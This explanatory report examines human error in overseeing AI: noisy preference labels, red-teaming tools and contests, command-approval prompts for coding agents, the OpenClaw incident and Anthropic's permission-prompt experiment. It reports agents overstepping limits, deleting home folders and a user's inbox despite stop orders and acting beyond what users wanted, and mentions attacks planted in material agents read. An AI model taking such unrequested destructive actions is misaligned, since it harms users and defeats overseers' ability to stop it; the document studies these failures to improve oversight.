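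Newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates during training whether each comparison is correct, reversed or a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, which in effect replaces the single slip rate with a separate one for each label. Each weight starts at 1 and falls when the partly trained model's predictions strongly contradict the label. A label has no effect at a weight of 0.5 and counts as reversed at 0.

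Luo and colleagues tested these methods on a small language model, using about 20,000 comparisons, some of which they had reversed at random. They used a reward model to compare the resulting answers with those of ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means a method matched that baseline.

| Training method | None reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
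|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Hedging every label | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Subtracting expected slips | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| *PLC-DPO* | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two newest methods lost no points even when 30% of the labels were wrong, a far higher error rate than slips alone are likely to cause. Ordinary DPO lost about 4 points when 10% were wrong, so at a slip rate of 1% or 2% it would probably lose less than one.

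However, the new methods do not succeed by finding the wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* spread its corrections evenly, so when 20% of the labels were reversed, those labels received 20% of the correction. Luo and colleagues' method was better targeted, but it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed, so part of their advantage may come from training less aggressively on every label or from errors already in the data. A developer could use them to train a model, but their flags are not a reliable measure of how often reviewers slip.

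Having only one label per pair limits what any method can learn. If the true gap is 3, about 5% of people sincerely prefer the lower-scoring answer. With a slip rate of 1%, only about one in six labels for that answer is a slip, and the rest are sincere preferences. Reversing all of these labels would make the data less accurate. At a gap of 6 and the same slip rate, about four in five are slips.

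Simulations by Luo and colleagues fit this pattern. When they reversed labels only on pairs that at least 97% of people would judge the same way, their method caught 95% of the reversals, and 91% of its flags were correct. It removed about four fifths of the damage to the direction of the learned preferences, which is the relative weight the model gives to different qualities of an answer. When they reversed labels at random across all pairs, the method greatly improved the estimated strength of the preferences but barely changed their direction.

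Reversals that follow a pattern are harder to correct than random ones. Luo and colleagues also simulated reversals that depended on a feature of the answers unrelated to their quality. Their method removed about 28% of the extra error these caused, compared with 53% for random reversals. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model when labels were reversed according to length, so that shorter answers seemed better. Once at least 20% were reversed, Dr. DPO, an established method for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO, although the paper's new method held up better. A labelling tool could create this pattern by accident, for example if long answers push their own button off the screen.

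*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes using each comparison's features to estimate the chance that its label was reversed. Luo and colleagues point out that the approach's guarantee holds only if the developer has modelled the errors correctly. The labelling tool could supply some of these features by recording how quickly the reviewer chose, which side each answer was on and whether the buttons had moved. Developers could then check whether clear-cut pairs are mislabelled more often under particular conditions.

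## How much do red-teaming tools affect what red-teamers find?

Interface friction probably harms red-teaming more than slips do. If a tool doubles the time each attempt takes, people find about half as many failures, and the data don't show which ones they missed. Redwood Research measured this effect in 2022, when people still did most red-teaming by hand.

### A filter for violent stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a Redwood project in which one language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely the new sentence was to describe a character being injured, and blocked it if the estimate was too high. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful AI system might cause, so Redwood wanted a filter that practically never let one through. It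 paid contractors to search for injuries that the classifier wrongly accepted, trained the classifier on what they found, and had them search again.

At first the contractors wrote their own passages on a web page that showed the classifier's score. For the last round, Redwood gave them a better tool that supplied a passage already containing an injury, highlighted the words most likely to affect the score, and suggested replacements. The score changed as contractors edited, and they could submit a passage only once it fell below 5%.

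### How much faster was the tool?

In an informal test, one contractor succeeded every 20 minutes with the tool and once in 3.5 hours without it, which suggests a tenfold difference.

Ziegler and colleagues later ran a proper comparison in which several contractors attacked both the first classifier and the hardened one, which Redwood had trained on all the earlier attacks. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

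| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Hardened | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the first classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the hardened one. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* rounds this up to "twice as fast".

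The tenfold figure was too high mainly because the time without the tool came from a single success. If successes come at random but at a steady rate, one success in 3.5 hours is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 40 minutes to more than five days per success. The later average of 44 minutes falls just inside that range. The contractor may also have been unusually slow without the tool, perhaps because they were used to having it.

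Even the later comparison was small. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports in its conference proceedings abstract that training on attacks tripled the time contractors needed to find attacks without the tool. The final version gives a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

These times also show why a developer should not change tools between two safety tests. Hardening the classifier roughly doubled the time to find a failure, with or without the tool. But if a developer had tested the first classifier without the tool (20 minutes) and the hardened one with it (26 minutes), the classifier would have seemed to improve by only 30%. If the developer had instead used the tool only in the first test, the time would have risen from 13 minutes to 44, and the improvement would have seemed more than threefold.

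Redwood never tested the highlighting and the suggested words separately, so nobody knows which helped. Contractors said the work was much more frustrating without the tool. This could matter a lot over months of work, because frustrated people may stop trying difficult ideas. Measuring minutes per success wouldn't necessarily show that effect.

### What the score left out

A submission was useful only if the classifier accepted the passage and the passage contained an injury. The software enforced the first condition but left the second to the contractor's judgment, where most of the quality problems arose.

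Many submissions were borderline. In one typical example, a character only hints that someone's throat was cut the day before. After Redwood gave contractors feedback, the share of submissions that were clearly valid rose from about 40% to about 70%. If contractors kept working at the same speed, this change alone produced 1.75 times as many clearly valid examples per hour, a slightly larger gain than the tool's effect on speed.

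Redwood blames its own instructions for the borderline cases. It had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they moved towards the least obvious injuries. The screen showed them the score but no measure of how serious the injury was.

After the paper came out, a Redwood researcher used the tool to find a more serious failure. In about 40 minutes, the researcher wrote a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies, but the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Redwood guesses that the tool saves much more time on examples like this than on borderline ones, but did not measure the difference.

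The contractors also tended to repeat themselves. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler says they relied on a handful of strategies and almost certainly missed others. Giving them passages to edit reduced the creativity they needed, but it may also have kept their examples close to those passages. Redwood Research updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so a trick that worked could keep working for a long time. It now thinks it should have retrained the classifier much more often, which would have forced contractors to find new strategies.

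This repetition makes the doubling in search time harder to interpret. Redwood suspects that the classifier partly learned to recognise text that contractors had edited with the tool, without getting much better at recognising injuries in general. If so, a red team with a different tool might have found the hardened classifier easier to fool than these times suggest.

### Two misses or three

Redwood also tested its classifiers on 100,033 passages that nobody had edited to fool them. Labellers judged that 2,447 of these contained an injury. At the strict limits Redwood chose, three of its four classifiers each missed two injuries and the other missed three.

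A difference of one miss is too small to rank the classifiers, even if every label is right. A single wrong label could also create or remove that difference. The classifiers accepted about three quarters of harmless passages, so if labellers wrongly marked a harmless passage as injurious, a classifier would probably accept it and appear to have missed an injury.

To reduce such errors, two people labelled each passage and a more trusted person settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 391 passages, or 0.39%. If they made errors independently and at the same rate on every kind of passage, each would have mislabelled about 0.2% of passages, counting both slips and mistakes. Even after the tie-break, about one harmless passage would still be wrongly labelled as containing an injury, an error as large as the difference between the classifiers.

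This error rate is near the bottom of the range that evidence from other fields suggested for slips, but it mostly reflects harmless passages. If all 391 disagreements concerned real injuries, labellers could have missed nearly 9% of the injuries they saw. Fleck and Mitroff's results for rare targets are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

The labels on passages written to fool the classifier were even less certain, with disagreements on 10.2% of them. Labellers were supposed to choose between "Yes", "No" and "Unsure", but a miscommunication with the vendor left "Unsure" out of the form for the ordinary test passages. Redwood then removed it from the test of edited passages too, for consistency. Ziegler and colleagues report that, as a result, labellers marked many borderline passages "Yes".

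During training, Redwood had treated "Unsure" as "Yes" to make the classifier cautious, so the missing "Unsure" option would have made little difference there. In a test, however, the missing option causes doubtful cases to be counted as failures. Contractors were especially likely to submit borderline passages against the more robust classifiers, so this probably made the hardened classifier look somewhat worse than it was.

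Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury was also too broad for testing. He would have preferred to test against a narrow definition, limited to clear catastrophes, and train against a wider one as a safety margin. Labellers would then argue mostly about cases in the margin, which would affect the measured failure rate much less.

### Fifty minutes at a time

Public red-teaming exercises involve far more people, but each person usually has little time. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, contestants had 50 minutes to attack chatbots from several leading companies, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. They chose from 21 challenges on a board, such as getting a chatbot to do a sum wrong or reveal a hidden credit card number.

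The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, an average of fewer than three submissions per person. Judges accepted 2,702 submissions, which is 42%, although the slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%.

The board strongly influenced what people looked for. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, and a challenge about unequal treatment of majority and minority groups drew 191. The second required people to compare a chatbot's answers about two groups, which takes longer than spotting a credit card number. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that participants earned points for each completed challenge and appeared on a leaderboard, so they had good reason to avoid slow ones. The small number of conversations about unequal treatment is therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots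 treat groups unequally.

Acceptance rates have a similar problem, because they are shares of what people chose to submit. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths and 45% of those for legal misinformation. A wrong sum is easy to recognise, whereas someone who isn't a lawyer may submit a correct statement of the law or overlook a false one.

The judges did not always agree either. One participant got a chatbot to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this broke the rule against calling some groups less valuable. They needed a clearer definition to settle the question, and an undo key would not have helped.

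Red-teamers given a short slot are also likely to miss failures that take a long time to find. Suppose a failure takes five hours to find on average, and a person is equally likely to find it at any moment. About 85% of people would not find it in 50 minutes, but more than 300 people in a crowd of 2,244 would. If finding it first requires hours of learning how a particular chatbot behaves, though, the whole crowd might miss it, because each person starts without that knowledge.

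Even willing participants can try only a few attacks in one sitting. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made an average of 4.1 attacks each in about 45 minutes, with an average of 6.7 conversational turns per attack. Of the 82 attacks, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. A form with only "success" and "failure" as options would have forced a choice on the ambiguous attacks, about one in six.

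Longer exercises give participants more time to keep trying. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. This rate isn't comparable with the 42% at DEF CON, because it covers every attempt and not just those that people submitted. The organisers chose the 44 harmful behaviours that counted, so even a month of searching could not reveal much about any others.

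### A form without a box for "unsafe"

The next DEF CON exercise, in 2024, asked for evidence of systematic flaws instead of single bad answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants filed 200 reports on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants could submit data through a programming interface or a simple web page. The organisers had meant the web page as a warm-up, but most of the reports they accepted came through it because it took much less work.

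The web page gave participants no way to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgments in a free-text field. McGregor and colleagues call a field for marking answers the most powerful addition they could make. It would let reviewers count how often a flaw occurs and see exactly which answers a participant considers harmful. Spot checks found several reports in which the participant's argument didn't match the data, and free text makes it hard to tell whether the cause was a slip, a misunderstanding or an attempt to win money.

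The prizes changed the findings too. Many participants began by submitting single prompts that got past the model's safeguards, which the organisers did not think were enough to show a systematic flaw. To keep people engaged, the organisers introduced a $50 prize for interesting single cases alongside $500 for systematic ones. Participants then mass-produced cases of one familiar kind, and by the end of the first day the organisers had stopped paying $50 for them.

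Still, McGregor and colleagues think the small $50 awards were worth offering. One security engineer started with single prompts and became frustrated when the organisers rejected them, but he kept going because of the awards. After several conversations with the reviewers, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he eventually earned $2,350. The organisers concluded that he could have learned some of this from a report template and clear examples. As with Redwood's contractors, explaining what counted as a good submission seems to have mattered at least as much as making submission faster.

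### People beside automated attackers

Language models now write many of the attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) claims in its title to cut the work "from weeks to hours", a much larger time saving than Redwood's tool offered. People still run public exercises, including a second multilingual one by Singapore's IMDA in 2026, but human red-teamers increasingly direct or check machines.

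Some new tools keep a person in charge of the attack while a model suggests variations. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) tested one with 11 practitioners, who could describe a character and have the tool rewrite prompts from that character's viewpoint. Everyone first worked without the tool for about ten minutes, so practice could explain part of any later improvement. Redwood's older comparison of times with and without its tool is still more informative about speed.

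When the attacker is fully automated, a person's main contribution may be the instructions. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five exercises for human red-teamers and had a model rewrite them into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. An attacking model then used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five targets, which were other models or copies of itself, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

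Naming a harm more specifically in the instructions had a modest effect. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad area, 16.1% when they named a narrower one, and 17.3% when they added a particular example of harm. The choice of area mattered more. Changing it typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. A test report without the instructions therefore omits information nearly as important as the name of the model.

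Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that explicitly defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. These two results are weaker evidence because the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. Five sets are too few to separate these effects, even with thousands of attacks. The experiment also didn't include human red-teamers, who might respond quite differently to a definition.

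A contractor who misreads a red-teaming task produces some bad examples, and a colleague may notice. But if the person setting up an automated test pastes in the wrong description of harm, every attack in the run is aimed at the wrong target. Reading a few attacks before starting the full run would be a quick way to catch this slip.

People still have to decide what counts as a failure. Redwood could not automate that step in 2022, because a model that reliably recognised injuries would already have been the filter it wanted. Feffer and colleagues had too many results to read, so they used a single AI judge and acknowledge that their numbers depend on it. They read some of the output themselves, including accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. A developer who relies on such a judge could have people label a random sample of its verdicts, including attacks it marked as unsuccessful, because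 otherwise nobody would see the failures it missed.

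## What goes wrong when supervisors must read or type commands?

People who supervise AI agents check the commands an agent proposes to run and type their own to direct or stop it. Someone typing a command can make many more errors than a reviewer choosing between two buttons, who has only one wrong option. Some wrong commands are also valid, so the computer carries them out.

Researchers began testing command languages when nearly everyone used computers by typing. In *The Natural Language of Interactive Systems*, Ledgard, Whiteside and colleagues (1980) compared two text editors with the same functions, one using commands that resembled short English phrases and the other using terse, symbolic ones. People got more editing done and made fewer errors with the English-like commands. In *Interface Design and Multivariate Analysis of UNIX Command Use*, Hanson, Kraut and Farber (1984) recorded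 what people typed during everyday work in UNIX, an operating system whose short commands coding agents still use. They found that errors were far more common with some commands than with others.

Familiar words help people find the right command, but they do little to prevent a wrong value in an otherwise valid command. "Remove 40 servers" is as valid and as easy to read as "remove 4 servers".

### One wrong input at Amazon

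On 28 February 2017, a member of Amazon's storage team was investigating why the billing system for S3, the company's online storage service, was running slowly. Following an established playbook, they entered a command to remove a few servers. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), one input was wrong, and the command removed more than intended.

The extra servers supported two other parts of S3, the index of where every object in the region was stored and the system that allocated space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, so the restart took longer than expected. People could not retrieve any files for almost three hours, and S3 took more than four hours to return to normal.

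Other Amazon services that depended on S3 failed too. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update the page that shows customers which services are working, because the tool for updating it also relied on S3.

Amazon has not published the command or explained whether the team member mistyped a value (a slip) or misunderstood what to enter (a mistake). A slip seems more likely, since the playbook presumably supplied the right plan.

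Amazon's remedies work in either case. The tool now removes servers more slowly, which gives people more time to notice an error. It also blocks any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity, a hard limit of the kind Citigroup's London desk lacked.

### What a permission prompt leaves out

An AI agent usually writes the commands, and a person reads them. Agents also make mistakes in how they write a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". On a UNIX command line, "~" alone means the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead. In another case, misplaced quotation marks made a command wipe an entire drive. To stop an error like this, a person has to notice that a character or two is missing from a command that otherwise makes sense.

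Sometimes a supervisor can't find the problem by reading the command, because the problem is in a file that the command runs. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples is "python3 setup.py", which runs the Python program stored in setup.py. Programmers often use a file with this name to install software, so the command looks routine. But the prompt shows only the file's name, so the supervisor sees the same line whether the program installs a package or overwrites the user's settings.

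A person who approves this command and loses their settings pressed the key they meant to press but was wrong about what the command would do, so the error is not a slip. Moving the "yes" and "no" buttons further apart would not have prevented it, and years of programming experience would have helped only if the person had opened the file and read it.

Long commands can have the opposite problem and show too much detail. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in one file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message in case it didn't, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. The script contained everything the user needed to judge it, but the user had to find the one part that changed anything. One of the options was to approve the script and not be asked again about "sed -i", the command that made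 the change. That command can edit other files just as easily.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. About 70% came from GitHub, where programmers share software and report faults. They identified uninformative approval prompts as a cause in 31 reports (11%). In 80 reports, the agent had been free to act without asking, often because users found the prompts too frequent.

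The 11% doesn't measure how often approvals go wrong, because people rarely report approvals that went well. The collection also includes 83 weaknesses not shown to have harmed anyone and 49 demonstrations of attacks. But people who approve a harmful command may blame the agent and not mention the approval prompt, so the true number of such cases among the 290 could be higher.

Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports that include this information. That figure is probably inflated, because people can't report damage they never discover. Still, it suggests that the effect of a command is often much easier to see afterwards than to predict from its text.

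Agent systems still commonly ask people to approve raw commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 widely used agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. They conclude that most of these prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives people very little information for deciding whether to approve it. A few systems show even less, asking only whether to allow an action. The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed some details of what users see.

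Interfaces often show file edits more clearly than commands. Claude Code, for example, shows the lines that an edit would remove and add. But an agent can usually make the same edit with a shell command, as Codex did, and then the person sees the command instead. How clearly people can see a change therefore depends partly on which method the agent uses.

The software that determines when to prompt the supervisor can also fail to recognise dangerous commands. Three of the six agent programs that Zhong and colleagues compared come with more than a hundred rules for recognising safe or dangerous commands by their text. A rule against "rm", the usual command for deleting files, doesn't catch a Python program that deletes the same file, so the supervisor may never see a prompt.

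### Run first, review afterwards

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent run a command before the user has to judge it. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. At the end of the task, the user sees which files the agent created, changed, deleted or renamed, and can keep or discard the changes. The user doesn't have to guess beforehand what a command like "python3 setup.py" will do.

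This doesn't work for secrets, because reading a password can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file rather than the command. A user can answer "Read my private key?" without understanding the program that would read it.

YoloFS shows agents what their commands have changed. Agents using it noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the agent thought the changes were part of the job and left them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with and without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less often when using it.

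Those three tasks show how much still depends on the user recognising the bad change in the final review. A list of 200 changed files may be no easier to check than a long command. YoloFS also can undo only changes to files, so someone still has to judge other actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, before they happen.

### Stating the consequence

For actions like these, a prompt can describe what would happen if the person said yes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks fine. The problem is how the agent made the file, which an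 ordinary prompt doesn't show.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per group. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The first group saw a short description of the action. The second also saw its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third group's prompt added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth group got the same facts as the third, arranged around a statement of the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". Participants still had to decide for themselves whether this broke the restriction.

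| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Stating the consequence did seem to save people about five seconds per decision.

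People also became more willing to refuse requests in general. The signal detection formulas from visual search can separate this from better judgment, if H is the share of unsafe requests that people refused and F is the share of harmless requests they refused. When the request states the consequence instead of giving a short description, c falls from about 0.75 to 0.19, which reflects the greater willingness to refuse, and d′ rises from about 1.3 to 1.8, which shows that people also got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. Even without better judgment, the greater willingness to refuse would have cut unsafe approvals from 55% to about 43%.

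The second row of the table shows that people who saw the technical details approved fewer unsafe requests than people who saw only a short description, although with 20 people in each group this difference is also uncertain. Replacing the raw command with a friendly summary could therefore make decisions worse.

The unsafe requests in this study came from instructions planted in material the agent read. The prompt described the file's history, not the agent's reasons, so an agent that copied the wrong rows by accident should produce much the same screen. The proportion of unsafe requests matters more than their cause. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to read carefully. If only one in a thousand were unsafe, people would probably miss a larger share of them, as they do in visual search when targets are rare.

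The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequences. In practice, software has to work out the consequences, and in a separate test Hossain and colleagues' software detected 107 of 120 violations. A person relying on its statements could easily approve the other 13. Even correct statements didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests when shown the log and 7 of 30 when shown the consequence.

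None of the scenarios involved running a program like setup.py. Software would have to analyse such a program, or run it somewhere safe first as YoloFS does, to state in advance what running it would do.

### "STOP OPENCLAW"

Supervisors can also have trouble controlling an agent by typing commands while it is working. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, could not stop an agent called OpenClaw from deleting her email. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

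Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces Yue's account. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program summarises older parts of a conversation to make room for new ones. Yue says her instruction was lost in the summary. She calls this a "rookie mistake" in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

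Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one meant to repeat until all the old email was gone. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that Yue ran to the computer and shut down the processes herself.

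It looks as though the agent read three clear orders and disobeyed them. OpenClaw's code and documentation suggest a different explanation.

OpenClaw could abort a task when it received certain words, without waiting for the AI model to process them. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made soon after the incident, shows that the old list had only six: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Users could also type "/stop". Capitalization didn't matter, but the message otherwise had to match exactly, and none of Yue's three orders did. "STOP" would have worked, but "STOP OPENCLAW" did not, and even "stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark.

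The program therefore treated her orders as ordinary messages. *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from January published by the related project OpenSkyNet, explains that by default the program held new messages until the current task was finished, then delivered them together. With that setting, the model would not have received Yue's orders until it had finished deleting. The chat would still have shown at once that the agent was "typing", which might well have convinced her that it had received her orders.

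Nobody has published Yue's settings, so this explanation isn't certain. She could have chosen an option that passes new messages to the model between actions, in which case the model did read her orders and carried on anyway. But Willison's description of the screenshot mentions no reply to her question at 6:00, which fits the first explanation better.

The agent most likely started deleting because it had lost an instruction, and kept going because the program didn't recognise Yue's wording and held her messages back. Zhong and colleagues found lost instructions in 28 of their 290 reports, and they point out that even a better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. But they also found 38 reports in which the agent still had the instruction and ignored it.

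Yue typed exactly what she meant, and any person would have understood her. The failure is closest to a mode error, because the agent reads "Do not do that" immediately when it is idle, but the same message in the same chat window may have to wait when it is busy.

### Longer lists and outside switches

OpenClaw responded by extending the list to 20 phrases, including two of Yue's, and ignoring trailing punctuation. The list still lacked "do not do that" at first. OpenClaw later added it, along with stop words in languages such as Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, according to its February release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

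According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message must still match a listed phrase exactly to trigger an abort, so "Stop, that's the wrong inbox" would not work. A program that reacted to every "stop" would abort when someone asked about a bus stop. But while an agent is deleting things, an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than a missed one.

The current documentation no longer lists "wait", one of the original six words. Someone who learned the old list may not find that out until they need to use the word.

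Messages that don't match now reach the model during the task by default, but OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that commands already running finish first. If a single command loops until the inbox is empty, the order could still arrive too late. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent to do it, which may not work if the agent is the problem.

Even the proper command, "/stop", has failed. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) describes a June fix for a fault that made it do nothing while the program was compacting the conversation at a user's request. OpenClaw's web page has a Stop button, so users there don't have to word a command correctly, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone.

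Yue eventually shut down the processes on the computer, which doesn't depend on how an order is worded or on the model reading and obeying it. But she spent about three minutes typing first, and stopping an agent doesn't restore what it has already deleted.

Someone running several agents also has to shut down the right one. If they pick the wrong one, the dangerous agent keeps working while a harmless one stops, and they may not notice until they check.

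## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for permission?

Agent systems ask for permission so that a person can stop a harmful command before it runs, rather than rush to interrupt it, as Yue did. This works only if people notice the harmful command among many harmless ones. Anthropic tested whether they do and published the results in August 2026, when it changed how Claude Code handles approvals.

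### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

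Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. With this many people, chance could shift that figure by about two points. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier model behind Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the tester stopped and how many only the classifier stopped, and the other numbers in this table follow from those.

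| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so combining their review with the check would have stopped 6 more commands than the check alone.

A check could score 89% by blocking nearly everything, so its false alarms matter too. Anthropic doesn't report them for this experiment, nor how many harmless commands the testers refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic concluded that replacing a careful human reviewer with the check was "arguably a regression". The later experiment doesn't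 contradict this, because most of the testers were evidently not reviewing carefully.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

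### Habit, confusion or indifference

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more permission prompts. The experiment seems to show it clearly, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Dozens of harmless prompts could easily make approval a habit, and the low-prevalence effect would lead people to miss a larger share of dangerous commands when these are so rare.

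But even the fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had stayed that alert, there would have been about 36 more refusals and still more than 870 approvals. So fatigue that built up during the session explains only a small part of the failures.

The drop from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided when the command would appear. Testers who clicked quickly without reading would have been more likely than careful ones to reach 50 prompts, so they may have made up a larger share of the later group.

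Testers might have approved for several other reasons. Some probably had already formed the habit with other tools and clicked through, much as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. Others may have read the command without understanding it, since a single character can make a routine command destructive. A few may have spotted the danger just as they pressed the key, and an undo key like the one in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment would have revealed those slips.

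Some testers may also have understood the command and not minded it, because it didn't threaten their own files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey in which 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People would therefore probably refuse more than 13.6% of such commands on a project they cared about.

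The experiment also tested only one kind of prompt, so it can't show whether a better one would have helped. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better when the prompt stated the consequence, although half the requests they saw were unsafe.

The volunteers who saw only a short description scored 57% on comprehension, compared with 82% for those who saw the consequence. The first group approved many unsafe requests, even though they made only 12 decisions and had little time to grow tired. So confusion is a plausible cause of many of the testers' approvals too, though these results don't show how many.

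A follow-up experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would randomize when the dangerous command appears, give half the testers a prompt that states the consequence, and ask everyone afterwards what the command would have done. Testers who approved the command but could explain the danger probably acted out of habit or indifference.

### Approvals in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but if nearly all commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

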